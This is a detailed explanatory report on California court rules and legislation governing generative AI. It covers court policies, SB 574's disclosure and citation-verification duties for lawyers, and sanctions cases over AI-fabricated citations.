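The first item depends on what counts as "public". Under the official text, a system is public if people other than court staff and judges can see what the court enters or use it to train AI. A system that the court creates or manages is not public, even if it is a chatbot that answers the public's questions. So a clerk could not paste the café owner's confidential fee waiver request into an ordinary consumer chatbot, but might be able to use a program that the court runs.

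The disclosure requirement is weak. Model guidelines from February 2025 called for disclosure when AI had produced a "substantial" portion of something shown to the public, according to Bloomberg Law's *California State Courts Given Model Policy for Generative AI Use* (2025). By July, the rule required disclosure only when the work consisted entirely of AI output. If a chatbot writes a court's guide to small claims and a clerk rewrites one paragraph, the rule no longer requires a label.

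Individual courts can ask for more detail. Santa Barbara Superior Court's policy (2025) says that a label should describe how the court used AI and identify the system. The policy file is dated December 15, 2025, the day of the deadline.

Santa Clara's Rule 10 is stricter with people who file ex parte papers than Rule 10.430 is with court staff, since filers must disclose AI text even if it makes up a small part of the document. The difference is arguably justified, because a judge may grant a search warrant based on one affidavit, and a mistake in it could do far more harm than a mistake in a guide to small claims. But the difference would be easier to defend if the courts' own disclosure threshold were lower than 100%.

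### Standard 10.80 and judges' decisions

ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says* explains that a policy under Rule 10.430 must cover court staff's use of AI for any purpose, but judges' use only for tasks outside their "adjudicative role". The rule therefore doesn't require a policy to cover how judges use AI when deciding cases.

Standard 10.80 covers that work. It recommends that judges take much the same precautions with confidential information, accuracy and bias, and consider whether to disclose AI use in material they give to the public. Like the rest of the Standards of Judicial Administration, it is not binding. The council was presumably wary of telling judges how to reach their decisions, and the state's code of judicial ethics already applies to them.

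In the café case, the rules that apply depend on who is using the chatbot. The table assumes that the court allows generative AI.

| Who uses the chatbot | For what | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| Café owner | Her complaint | Section 128.7 and, in Santa Clara, local Rule 10 |
| Clerk | A public guide to filing fees | The court's policy under Rule 10.430 |
| Research attorney | A memo on the contractor's demurrer | The court's policy under Rule 10.430 |
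| Judge | A staff training plan | The court's policy under Rule 10.430 |
| Judge | The tentative ruling on the demurrer | Standard 10.80 and judicial ethics |

The research attorney and the judge may use the same program on the same legal question. The court's policy requires the attorney to check the output, while Standard 10.80 only recommends that the judge do so.

Rule 10.430 places no duty on people who file papers. If the contractor's lawyer cites an invented case, he may have breached section 128.7, but not Rule 10.430. A court that chose a ban would stop its clerks from using ChatGPT, but the café owner could still use it to draft her whole complaint. The Judicial Council of California's proposal was about the risks of AI in "court-related work", and the task force's job was to develop policy for the judicial branch, so headlines about California courts adopting AI rules can easily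 give the wrong impression.

A court's choice between a policy and a ban can still affect filers indirectly, because a ban prevents the court from using generative AI to summarize long motions or look for suspicious citations. Courts that allow it can experiment, and by May 2026 some California judges were testing an AI clerk, according to Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026).

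### What the 58 superior courts chose

Most courts seem to have wanted generative AI even before the rule existed. In February 2025, Judicial Council members heard that 38 California courts were already using it or planned to, Bloomberg Law reported. When the council approved the rule that July, the task force's chair stressed that courts could adopt or ban the technology, according to *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges* (Clough, 2025).

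The best evidence of how the courts used that freedom is an investigation by the legal news service Law360. *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on March 20 that a majority of the 58 superior courts, meaning at least 30, had decided to allow generative AI in their work. The true number could be much higher. The state courts' news site repeated the finding the same day under the same title (California Courts Newsroom, 2026), but it linked to the Law360 investigation and was not a second count.

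Santa Clara and San Francisco should each have had either a policy on AI use or a ban since December 15, 2025. Both probably have a policy, since most California courts chose one. Santa Clara's Rule 10 also opens by crediting AI tools with "innovation and efficiency", which would be odd if the court had banned its own staff from using them. Anyone can check by asking either court for the document under Rule 10.500, which gives the public access to courts' administrative records.

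## Must people who file court papers say that they used AI?

Today, people who file court papers usually don't have to say that they used AI. From January 1, 2027, SB 574 will require lawyers in both counties to tell the court when they have used generative AI. People without lawyers will have to do so only in the ex parte papers that Santa Clara's Rule 10 already covers.

| Who files, and where | Must disclose today? | Must disclose from January 1, 2027? |
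|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, Santa Clara | Only in ex parte papers that contain AI output | Yes, for every document submitted to the court |
| Lawyer, San Francisco | No | Yes, for every document submitted to the court |
| Self-represented litigant, Santa Clara | Only in ex parte papers that contain AI output | No change |
| Self-represented litigant, San Francisco | No | No change |

The table leaves out orders that judges make in particular cases, and either court could still change its local rules in January.

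The start date can fall in the middle of a motion. If the contractor's lawyer uses a chatbot for a demurrer he files in December and a reply he files in January, he presumably has to disclose it only for the reply. The café owner can use the same chatbot for her opposition without disclosing it, whichever month she files.

Even so, SB 574 should reach most AI-drafted complaints, because lawyers probably file more of them than self-represented litigants do.

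The statute also removes most of the doubt about whether Santa Clara's court had the power to require lawyers to disclose AI use in civil ex parte applications. That doubt remains for people who represent themselves, such as the café owner when she asks a judge to freeze the contractor's bank account.

### What SB 574 says about disclosure

Published accounts differ on whether SB 574 requires lawyers to disclose AI use. California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026), posted three days after the Legislature passed the bill, reports that lawyers must disclose when they use generative AI to produce documents for a court, as does Maxwell's *New California Laws Taking Effect In 2027 Target AI, Social Media, ICE* (2026). But Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (2026) lists lawyers' duties under the signed law and does not include disclosure.

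Lawyers who use generative AI to assist in the practice of law must disclose it to the court under Chapter 858 of the Statutes of 2026. GovBuddy reproduces the chaptered text, which is the official version of the signed law. It adds section 6068.1 to the Business and Professions Code, under which these lawyers "shall", among other duties, "disclose the use of generative artificial intelligence to the court". This duty applies to "all documents submitted to the court". For content that a lawyer provides to the public, such as an article on a firm's website, the lawyer only has to "consider" disclosure.

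The omission probably comes from the Legislative Counsel's digest, the official summary printed above the text of the law. The digest mentions confidentiality and verification and covers everything else with the words "among other things". Carolino's list of duties closely follows the digest.

Older accounts, including law firms' summaries from the spring, also cause confusion because they describe a weaker bill. In January, Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026) reported that lawyers wouldn't necessarily have to disclose AI use, which was correct at the time. When the Assembly privacy committee's analysis came out for a July 1 hearing, the bill still only asked lawyers to consider disclosure, and only for public content. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* traces the disclosure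 requirement to amendments printed on July 2.

The disclosure clause doesn't prescribe any wording, so one sentence in the document is presumably enough. It also doesn't require the lawyer to name the program or mark the passages it generated.

It also sets no minimum amount of use. Suppose the contractor's lawyer asks a chatbot to find cases on negligence and then writes every word of the memorandum himself. He has used generative AI to assist in the practice of law, so on a cautious reading he must disclose it. The same reasoning largely applies to a lawyer who uses a chatbot only to correct grammar.

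UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* points out that many court orders confuse AI in general with generative AI, and that Lexis and Westlaw, the main legal databases, have used AI to order search results for decades. The statute, SB 574, avoids this confusion by covering only systems that can generate text, images, video or audio resembling their training data, so ranking search results doesn't count. But legal databases now also summarize the cases they find, and a lawyer who relies on a summary has arguably used generative AI, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

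The law also does not define "the court". ComplexDiscovery raises the question of whether the duty applies when a California lawyer appears in federal court before a judge who has a separate AI order. Until that is settled, disclosing in both state and federal court is the safe course.

The Legislature put the clause among lawyers' professional duties, outside section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, so a judge can't use that section's sanctions procedure simply because a disclosure is missing. The more obvious way to enforce the clause is a complaint to the State Bar.

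### The other duties in SB 574

The law's broadest sentence is "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." It doesn't define the practice of law. According to ComplexDiscovery, Erin Fraser, a trusts and estates lawyer, objected in writing that California courts have never settled what the phrase means and that the ban could cover research, drafting and communication with clients. He called the bill potentially "an existential threat" to some legal AI tools.

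This seems overstated. The next sentence of the law regulates lawyers who use generative AI "to assist in the practice of law", and that rule would make little sense if all AI drafting were already illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight, whose alert Carolino summarizes, also thinks lawyers may use AI for research, drafting and similar work as long as they remain responsible for the legal judgment. A harder case is a firm whose software interviews a client, picks the claims and writes the complaint, which a lawyer then signs after a quick look. The ban probably applies there, though a court would have to decide how much review by the lawyer is enough.

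**Confidentiality.** Earlier versions of the bill barred lawyers from putting confidential information into "public" AI systems. The final text instead allows a lawyer to enter it only if access is restricted to the lawyer and to people the lawyer has authorized, who must be under a duty to protect it. A business account whose provider has signed a confidentiality agreement might meet this requirement even if a free account for the same chatbot does not.

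The protected information includes medical and financial details, dates of birth, and parties' addresses and phone numbers. Section 128.7 requires the café owner to put her address and any phone number on her complaint, which is a public document. If the contractor's lawyer uploads the complaint to a consumer chatbot for a summary, he has literally entered a party's address into an unrestricted system. He could argue that the words "other nonpublic information" limit the ban to details that are not already public, but blacking out the address would be easier.

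SB 574 imposes two verification duties. Lawyers who use generative AI in their practice must take "reasonable steps" to check its output and correct any errors. This applies to facts as well as citations, in client letters as well as briefs.

The rule on citations is stricter but narrower. The new sentence in section 128.7 bars any citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally verified", wherever it came from. But section 128.7 does not apply to discovery motions, which are disputes about the exchange of evidence. Suppose the café owner hires a lawyer, who asks the judge to make the contractor hand over his emails and cites a case copied from a colleague's old brief without checking it. The lawyer hasn't breached the citation rule, but if a chatbot supplied the case, the lawyer has still breached the duty to take reasonable steps.

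The law firm Farella Braun + Martel warned in May, according to ComplexDiscovery, that personal verification would stop the signing lawyer from delegating citation checks to junior staff and could raise the price of legal services. Legislators later softened the rule slightly by changing "the attorney responsible" to "an attorney responsible", a change shown in the version comparison on CalMatters' page for the bill. A junior lawyer working on the case might now qualify to do the verification, but a paralegal would not.

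The bill's history suggests that "verified" does not mean "read". Legislators deleted "read and" from the bill. They also never enacted a change, listed as agreed in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, that would have required the filing lawyer to certify that a lawyer had personally read every cited case. But a lawyer who only confirms that a case exists will miss a real case cited for something it never decided. Holland & Knight suggests that reasonable verification of AI output may mean confirming that the authority exists, is still good law and supports the point. It is hard to confirm all three without reading at least the relevant pages.

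Legislators also seem to have made a drafting mistake. Section 128.7 protects clients who have lawyers from fines for violations of "paragraph (2)", which used to cover unwarranted legal arguments. SB 574 made paragraph (2) the citation rule but didn't update the reference. Read literally, the law now protects the contractor from fines for his lawyer's unverified citations, but no longer for his lawyer's frivolous arguments. ComplexDiscovery pointed this out in August, but the wording stayed in the signed law.

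Arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom parties use instead of a court, may not delegate any part of their decisions to generative AI. They must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record.

The law requires less of judges. Its title mentions judicial officers, and a June version would have made them disclose whether anyone who researched or drafted a ruling had relied on generative AI. The final law instead requires the Judicial Council to "publicly revisit, and revise as necessary" Standard 10.80, the nonbinding advice on judges' use of AI in their decisions. Legislators had discussed a review every two years, but the signed law sets no deadline or interval. From January, the contractor's lawyer must tell the judge that a chatbot helped with a new motion, but a judge who uses one for the tentative ruling is only advised to consider telling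 the parties.

### The State Bar's proposals and guidance

On August 22, 2025, the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving principles from the Bar's AI guidance into the Rules of Professional Conduct. The Bar's ethics committee released a first draft of the amendments for comment in spring 2026. Pfefferkorn (2026), the Stanford HAI policy fellow, submitted a comment on the amendments and wrote of a "growing epidemic" of lawyers filing AI-tainted papers.

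The committee approved a revised draft in June, which the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes. It mostly changes the official comments, which explain the rules but are not themselves a basis for discipline:

- On candor toward a court, lawyers must verify before filing that no cited authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context".
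- On competence, lawyers must exercise professional judgment about what they put into an AI tool and what comes out. They must also verify authorities that they cite to clients and other parties.
- On communication, lawyers must consider whether to tell clients about their use of AI, depending on such things as the risks and how much the client understands.
- On confidentiality, a lawyer "reveals" information by exposing it to an AI tool if this creates a substantial risk of use that conflicts with the duty of confidentiality.
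- On supervision, managers must make reasonable efforts to set AI policies, and lawyers must properly instruct and supervise the assistants who use AI.

None of this requires a lawyer to tell the court about AI use, so that duty comes only from SB 574. The proposed comment is clearer than the statute on citations, though. Its phrase "taken out of context" plainly covers a real case that a lawyer misuses, while readers of the statute have to work out what "verified" means.

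The two confidentiality tests could also lead to different results for the same product. Suppose an AI company's engineers can technically open a lawyer's chats and have signed nothing about confidentiality, but the company deletes the chats within an hour and never trains on them. The lawyer would probably fail the access test in SB 574. Under the proposed comment, the lawyer could argue that the risk was not substantial.

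The second comment period closed on August 6, 2026. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists another, which runs until January 12, 2027. The Supreme Court must then adopt any changes before they take effect, so SB 574 will come into force first. The committee started this work long before the Stanford study, so the latest round is not a response to it.

On May 14, 2026, the State Bar of California's trustees approved its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which replaced a version from November 2023. The new version adds a section on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks without a prompt for each step. According to ComplexDiscovery, it advises lawyers to review every output before it reaches a court, and not to let such systems file pleadings or make substantive legal determinations without meaningful supervision. The guidance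 is advisory, but a lawyer who ignored it would find it harder to argue that a fabricated citation was an understandable mistake.

### San Mateo, New York and a federal judge in Oklahoma

Lawyers and self-represented litigants do not have to tell San Mateo County Superior Court that they used AI. Under the court's policy, they must thoroughly review any document that AI helped to prepare, and should independently verify its case citations. The court warns that unchecked citations may lead to sanctions, and advises against entering confidential or sensitive information into AI tools.

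The San Mateo policy relies on section 128.7, so it mainly explains a duty that filers already had. It is therefore less vulnerable to a challenge under Rule 3.20 than Santa Clara's disclosure duty, but it also adds little legal force. Its main use is to show people without lawyers how section 128.7 applies when they use a chatbot.

Chief Judge Scott L. Palk of the federal court in western Oklahoma requires much more. His *Disclosure and Certification Requirements* requires anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing, whether or not they have a lawyer, to say so in the document and name the tool. They must also certify that they have checked the accuracy of every portion the AI drafted, including the citations. The certification is the valuable part because it makes filers confirm the check when they might otherwise skip it. SB 574 requires lawyers to disclose and verify, but it doesn't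 require them to put the verification in writing.

A standing order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2025) supplies a statement to copy, with a blank for the name of the tool, and has the filer certify the review under penalty of perjury. A ready-made statement helps people without a lawyer, but the threat of a perjury charge may frighten some honest people out of using AI at all.

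In New York, whether filers must disclose AI use can depend on the judge. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) reports that Justice Peter Weinmann requires filers to name the program, identify the portions with AI material and certify that those portions are accurate. Justice Grace Hanlon requires disclosure and a statement that the filer has verified all citations. The state's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) has attached a policy and a model rule on AI in court papers to its annual report, presumably in part to make practice more uniform.

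California has largely avoided this patchwork in civil cases because Rule 3.20 leaves individual judges little room to issue general orders about motions. But a San Francisco judge who wanted Justice Weinmann's rule would probably have to persuade the Judicial Council or the Legislature first.

### Is disclosure worth requiring?

Judges have been asking for disclosure since at least 2023. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* quotes an order from June of that year, in which Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois required parties to identify the AI tool and explain how they had used it. The best argument for such orders is that a research attorney who has time to check only some of the citations can start with the papers in which AI was involved.

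How well a disclosure rule works depends on who complies. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 motions, use AI for 350 of them, and include fabricated citations in 20 of those 350. If everyone discloses, the court can find all 20 by checking 350 motions instead of 1,000.

But people who don't check their citations may not be careful about disclosure either. Suppose lawyers disclose AI use in 80% of the 330 sound AI-assisted motions, but in only half of the 20 that contain fabrications. The court then has 274 labeled motions and 726 unlabeled ones, and each group includes 10 with fabrications. The label is still useful, because a labeled motion is more than twice as likely to contain fabrications (3.6% against 1.4%). But a court that checked only the labeled motions would miss half of those with fabrications, and it might trust the unlabeled ones more than it should.

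The label is even less useful when most people use AI. About 72% of the complaints that self-represented litigants filed in Santa Clara in 2026 showed signs of AI drafting. If that share were accurate and all of those litigants disclosed their AI use, a clerk who set aside the labeled complaints would have set aside about 72 of every 100 and learned very little from the label.

The same thing could happen with lawyers, even though they seem to use AI less. Because SB 574 sets no minimum amount of use, the safest policy for a law firm is to put the same disclosure at the end of every document. Something similar happened with Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people about certain chemicals. So many businesses post the warning just in case that most people ignore it. A disclosure that had to name the tool and the passages would be harder to turn into boilerplate, but it would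 take longer to write and give the other side more to argue about. Even before the bill required disclosure, the Senate Appropriations Committee warned in a January 2026 analysis that it could lead to extra motions over prohibited AI conduct and disputes over sanctions.

Disclosure may also be unfair to the people who make it. A judge who learns on the first page that a chatbot helped may read the rest less charitably, even though AI use alone doesn't show whether a filing is good. The risk is probably greatest for a self-represented litigant with limited English, who may have used the chatbot only to make her account readable. This is a decent reason for SB 574 to leave out self-represented litigants, although the legislators may just have been thinking about the legal profession.

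Disclosure rules are also hard to enforce, because AI detectors make too many mistakes to prove that a particular lawyer used a chatbot and failed to say so. In practice, the proof will usually be an admission or a fabricated citation. A lawyer caught with a fabricated citation is already in trouble for it, and the missing disclosure makes that only somewhat worse.

A verification rule does better on most of these points. It targets the actual harm, which is a court or an opponent relying on law that doesn't exist. It treats an invented case the same way whether it came from ChatGPT or a careless associate, and nobody has to admit to anything embarrassing. A breach is much easier to prove, because anyone with a legal database can look up the citation and see that it isn't there.

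SB 574's weakness is that somebody has to check the citations. A motion with 20 invented citations looks the same when filed as one with 20 verified ones, and nothing in the bill helps the judge tell them apart. If the other side has no lawyer, an invented case may go unnoticed until a research attorney checks it. A rule about citations also does little for complaints, which may not cite any cases, and a court can't use a database to check whether a conversation described in a complaint was invented.

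Requiring verification seems a better general rule than requiring disclosure. Disclosure is most useful in ex parte papers, where Santa Clara's Rule 10 already requires it. A judge can also ask for it in a single case. Ropes & Gray describes a New York tax case in which the federal judge Vernon Broderick, whose disclosure rule had only recently taken effect, told the parties to declare which documents they had prepared with generative AI. A California judge who suspected a fabricated citation could probably order similar disclosure under the court's inherent powers, without a general rule.

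The disclosures that SB 574 requires from lawyers starting in January could also help check the Stanford estimate that about a third of lawyers' complaints in Santa Clara show signs of AI drafting. If only 5% of lawyers' complaints in 2027 came with a disclosure, either many lawyers would be breaking the law or the detectors would be greatly overstating AI use. The court would have to collect the disclosures to make this comparison, and SB 574 doesn't require it to.

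## What happens to a lawyer whose filing cites cases that do not exist?

If someone notices that a California lawyer's brief cites invented cases, the lawyer will usually have to explain them to the court and may then be fined. Recent fines have ranged from about $1,000 to $10,000, and any fine of $1,000 or more must be reported to the State Bar. The rulings with known dates all came before the Stanford study and before SB 574's verification duty takes effect.

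### Who notices, and what they can do about it

Opposing lawyers find many of the fake citations. In Los Angeles, the firm Novian & Novian asked an appeals court to strike a brief by the lawyer Fahim Farivar because it contained fabricated quotations and misstated cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025). The court fined Farivar $7,500 and held that a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents, whether or not AI wrote them.

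Some fabricated quotations are easy to miss because the cited case is real. In *Shayan v. Shakib* (2025), apparently the Farivar case, the California Court of Appeal described some quotations that rearranged words from the cited decision and others that only paraphrased it.

Telling the judge that an opponent has cited a nonexistent case does not always help. In *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a restraining order case in the California Court of Appeal, one side's lawyer had told the trial court that the other side's brief cited a case that did not exist. The citation was impossible on its face because it placed a 2005 decision in the fifth series of the appeal court's reports, which began in 2016. The trial court still ruled for the side that had cited it.

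Suppose the contractor's lawyer cites an invented case in his demurrer, and the café owner notices. She can ask for sanctions under section 128.7, but she must serve her motion on him and wait 21 days before filing it. If he withdraws or corrects the paper during this "safe harbor" period, he avoids the sanction (Sonoma County Superior Court, 2025). The hearing may be only about three weeks after he files, so she would have to spot the fake and serve her motion almost at once. If the fake is in an opposition, the judge will normally have ruled before the 21 days are up. A more practical option is to point out the fake in her own brief and let the judge decide what to do about it.

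The judge can then issue an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why the court should not punish him. Under section 128.7, the order also gives him 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, so a lawyer who admits the mistake quickly may pay nothing.

A court may first ask the lawyer for copies of the cases. In *Schlichter v. Kennedy*, the California Court of Appeal (2025) gave a lawyer five days to produce four decisions he had cited. On the sixth day he sent real cases with the same names but different citations, without explaining the difference. For example, he had cited *Riddle v. Harmon* as an 1865 decision but sent one from 1980. The court then ordered him to show cause and later fined him $1,750.

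Appeal courts have more freedom than trial courts to penalize invented citations. Section 907 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets them award damages for a frivolous appeal, and rule 8.276 lets them sanction any unreasonable violation of the court rules. One of those rules requires a brief to support each point with legal authority where possible, and an invented case is not authority. Neither section 907 nor rule 8.276 has a 21-day safe harbor.

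### Rulings from San Francisco and the First District

The most relevant local ruling is *Quinteros v. Harbor Distributing*, a proposed class action over wages in San Francisco. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief with nonexistent citations, fabricated quotations and serious misstatements of controlling cases. The trial judge ordered them to pay $5,000 to the other side and $1,000 to the court under section 128.7, according to Proskauer's *Quinteros v. Harbor Distrib., LLC* (2026). California Courts Newsroom's *'Worst Example of Misconduct'* (2026) seems to describe the same case. It reports a $6,000 sanction and takes its title from the judge's description of the lawyers' conduct.

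The First District, which hears appeals from San Francisco, upheld the sanction in June 2026. It held that the lawyers' procedural objections came too late because they had not raised them before the trial judge, and that their claim that the sanction was disproportionate to the misconduct was without merit. On September 2, the California Supreme Court declined to review the case or to "depublish" the opinion, so it can still be cited as precedent (California Courts Newsroom's *Calif. Supreme Court Lets Stand Attorney Sanctions for AI Hallucinations* (2026)). San Francisco had no local AI rule, but section 128.7 was sufficient authority for the sanction.

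In July, the First District fined Carlton Floyd, a lawyer in Eureka, $1,500 for an appellate brief with fabricated quotations and other errors produced by AI. Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026) reports that the court held that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to verify their authorities. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) suggests that a paralegal's check is not enough. It was published three days after the opinion and is probably about the same case.

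A web search found no similar ruling from a Santa Clara judge or from the Sixth District, which hears that county's appeals. Trial court orders are often hard to find online, so this is weak evidence that none exists. A published opinion from one appellate district generally binds superior courts statewide, so Santa Clara judges have to follow *Quinteros* unless the Sixth District or another court disagrees with it.

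### Noland v. Land of the Free

Most of these rulings build on *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which a Los Angeles panel of the California Court of Appeal published "as a warning" on September 12, 2025. The panel believed that no California court had addressed the problem before.

Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued over unpaid wages and commissions and lost without a trial. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, appealed. His opening brief contained 23 quotations from cases, of which 21 were fabricated, and his reply brief contained many more fabricated quotations. Most of the cases were real but did not contain the quoted words, and many had nothing to do with the point at issue. For example, he quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on the rules for repeated summary judgment motions, a subject that does not appear in the decision. A few cases did not exist, including one he cited to argue that the opposing lawyer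 deserved sanctions for making false statements.

Mostafavi said he wrote the first drafts himself and "enhanced" them with ChatGPT. He then checked the results for errors with other AI programs and filed them without reading them.

The court found the fabrications itself and ordered the lawyer to show cause. He apologized and asked to file corrected briefs, but argued against a fine. He said he had not known that AI invents legal sources. The court accepted this, but said that judges and the press had been discussing the problem for years and that the State Bar had warned lawyers in November 2023. He also called the errors isolated, but 21 of 23 quotations were fake.

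His best argument was that his legal points were sound, because other, real cases supported them. Section 128.7 seems to leave room for this defense, but the court rejected it. It quoted the federal decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and added that finding real authority was the lawyer's job and not the court's. (It also thought that his legal points were wrong.)

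The court could have dismissed the appeal, but it decided the merits and ruled against Noland. It did so because nothing suggested that she knew what her lawyer, Mostafavi, had done, and because the other side had answered her arguments. Mostafavi had to pay $10,000 to the court, which had spent a lot of time looking for cases that did not exist. By 2013, sanctions for frivolous appeals had ranged from $6,000 to $12,500, and the court noted that its costs had risen since then. It called $10,000 "conservative" and said it had taken Mostafavi's remorse into account. He also had to give his client a copy of the opinion, and the clerk sent one to the State Bar.

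The opposing side asked for all its legal fees and got nothing. It had not alerted the court to the fake citations, and seems to have learned of them only from the order to show cause. It had also failed to submit a declaration of its fees. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) suggests this may be the first decision to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations.

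The court gave lawyers an incentive to check the other side's citations, but probably not a duty, because it did not say that the opposing lawyer had done anything wrong. A lawyer who wants the other side to pay for time spent on fake citations has a reason to check for them, tell the judge early and keep a record of the time. But checking 23 quotations at ten minutes each takes almost four hours, and a client has to pay for that time even if every quotation is real.

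*Noland* is also stricter than SB 574 in requiring lawyers to have "personally read and verified" every citation. A lawyer who relied on the statute's looser wording and filed without reading the cases would be taking a risk, because reading them is a fundamental duty under *Noland*.

### The $999.99 fine and the State Bar

In 2026, a Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer for State Farm $999.99 for filing several motions with nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. A fine of $1,000 would have triggered a mandatory notice to the State Bar.

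Under the Business and Professions Code, a court that sanctions a lawyer must notify the State Bar (section 6086.7), and the lawyer must report the sanction too (section 6068(o)(3)), unless it is a fine of less than $1,000. Daily Journal's *When AI gets lawyers in trouble, sanctions and State Bar discipline loom* gives the threshold as "more than $1,000", but a fine of exactly $1,000 must also be reported, so the judge had to reduce the fine by a cent to avoid the requirement.

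The judge presumably thought the lawyer deserved a fine but not a disciplinary investigation. That seems lenient for several motions, since Floyd's fine for a single brief was only about $500 larger and was enough to require both reports. The State Farm lawyer could still be investigated, because anyone can complain to the State Bar, including the homeowner's lawyers who found the fakes.

The State Bar investigates reports, which do not automatically lead to discipline. It can bring charges in the State Bar Court or agree on a punishment with the lawyer. In February 2026, that court approved an agreement to discipline a Los Angeles lawyer whose appellate briefs were full of AI-generated quotations (Konnath, 2026, *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors*).

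Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* describes another agreement, involving a lawyer named Ardestani. She had blamed the false citations in a federal wage case on human error and suggested that she might have miscopied her handwritten notes. The federal judge fined her $1,500 and found that she had not been forthcoming. The State Bar Court counted this lack of candor against her, but counted her good character and 14 years without discipline in her favor.

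The State Bar Court runs an alternative discipline program for lawyers whose misconduct is connected to addiction or mental illness, and completing it can lead to lighter discipline. One lawyer accused of using nonexistent AI citations did not get in. The judge said she had been given no grounds for a referral and was unsure there could be any, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*. This seems right for an ordinary case, because trusting a chatbot too much is neither an addiction nor a mental illness. A lawyer who stopped checking citations during a severe depression might have a better argument.

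### When a judge signs an order that cites a fake case

Fake cases can also end up in a court's own orders. The best-documented California example is a dispute over a dog named Kyra, *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (better known as *Campos v. Munoz*), which the Fourth District Court of Appeal decided in March 2026.

Joan Torres wanted shared custody of Kyra after his domestic partnership with Leslie Munoz ended. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her for free. Munoz and Bonar relied on *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a 1984 California Supreme Court decision about emotional well-being in custody disputes. The case does not exist, and the cited volume and page belong to a criminal case. Munoz had found *Twigg* in a Reddit article by a blogger called Sassafras Patterdale.

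Torres's lawyer did not look up *Twigg*. A San Diego court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, ruled against Torres and told Torres's lawyer to write up the order. The lawyer cited *Twigg* and a second fake case in the order, and the commissioner approved it. Torres's side did not point out that the cases were invented until the appeal.

Bonar then insisted that both were "valid, published precedents" and accused the other side of incompetence. She supplied an exact decision date for *Twigg* and two more citations, all of them false. When the court ordered her to produce the decision, she admitted it did not exist. She said she had assumed somebody had already vetted the citations because they were in the superior court's record. At oral argument, she conceded the extra details might have come from AI tools.

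James Mixon, a managing attorney at the Second District Court of Appeal, calls this "citation laundering" in *Citation Laundering* (2026). An invented case looks more trustworthy each time it moves into a more official document. Here, it moved from a blogger's article to a sworn declaration and then to a signed order.

The appeal court held that a judge who relies in material part on fictional cases abuses his or her discretion, even if real cases could justify the result. But it did not reverse the order, because Torres had forfeited the argument. His own lawyer had drafted the order and never objected to the citations. She paid no fine, so Torres bore most of the consequences of her failure to check them. Noland had received a ruling on the merits because she was the client, but the mistake by Torres's lawyer directly hurt his appeal.

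The court fined Bonar $5,000, more than the $1,500 and $1,750 fines in earlier Fourth District cases, because she had persisted after the other side exposed the fake and had still not fully explained where the extra details came from. It ordered her to report the sanction to the State Bar and told the clerk to do the same. In a footnote, it recommended that the Judicial Council or another committee consider rules or guidelines on verifying citations, particularly in orders that the parties draft.

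Because of *Campos*, if the contractor's lawyer drafts an order that cites an invented case, the café owner should object before the judge signs it. If she waits until the appeal, the court might treat her more kindly than Torres because she did not write the order, but it could still hold that she objected too late.

### Prosecutors' false citations

False citations can do more harm in criminal cases, because they can help keep somebody in jail. In the fall of 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed papers with AI errors in four felony cases, according to *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026). One case involved a petition to release a man from jail.

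The district attorney's office at first played down the problem. It told the appeals court that "the errored citations belong to real cases", according to the petition quoted by Horvitz & Levy, an appellate law firm. The trial court reversed itself and held a new bail hearing, so the Third District dismissed the man's petition as moot. It also refused to sanction the prosecutors. In January 2026, the California Supreme Court overturned that refusal and noted that the Third District could appoint a referee to hear evidence.

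District Attorney Jesse Wilson's office conceded the next month that the errors bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations, according to *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* by Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit that helped the public defender bring the case. Wilson told the court that his office "was not fully prepared" for the risks of generative AI, Government Technology reports. He and his deputy said an audit going back 18 months had found no pattern of AI errors beyond the four cases. In August, the Third District decided to have a judge investigate and consider sanctions.

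In a sworn declaration that month, Madison Maxwell, who handled three of the four cases in her first job after law school, said her supervisor had urged prosecutors to use AI without any policy or training and had refused to let her report the errors immediately. She was trying to avoid sanctions herself, so her account needs checking, and the referee is well placed to do that.

Maxwell also said that she used AI to edit her papers and did not know that it could insert citations. Mostafavi's fake quotations appeared in a similar way, after he asked ChatGPT to improve his draft. Lawyers may be less careful when they ask a chatbot to improve their prose, because they do not expect it to add legal authorities.

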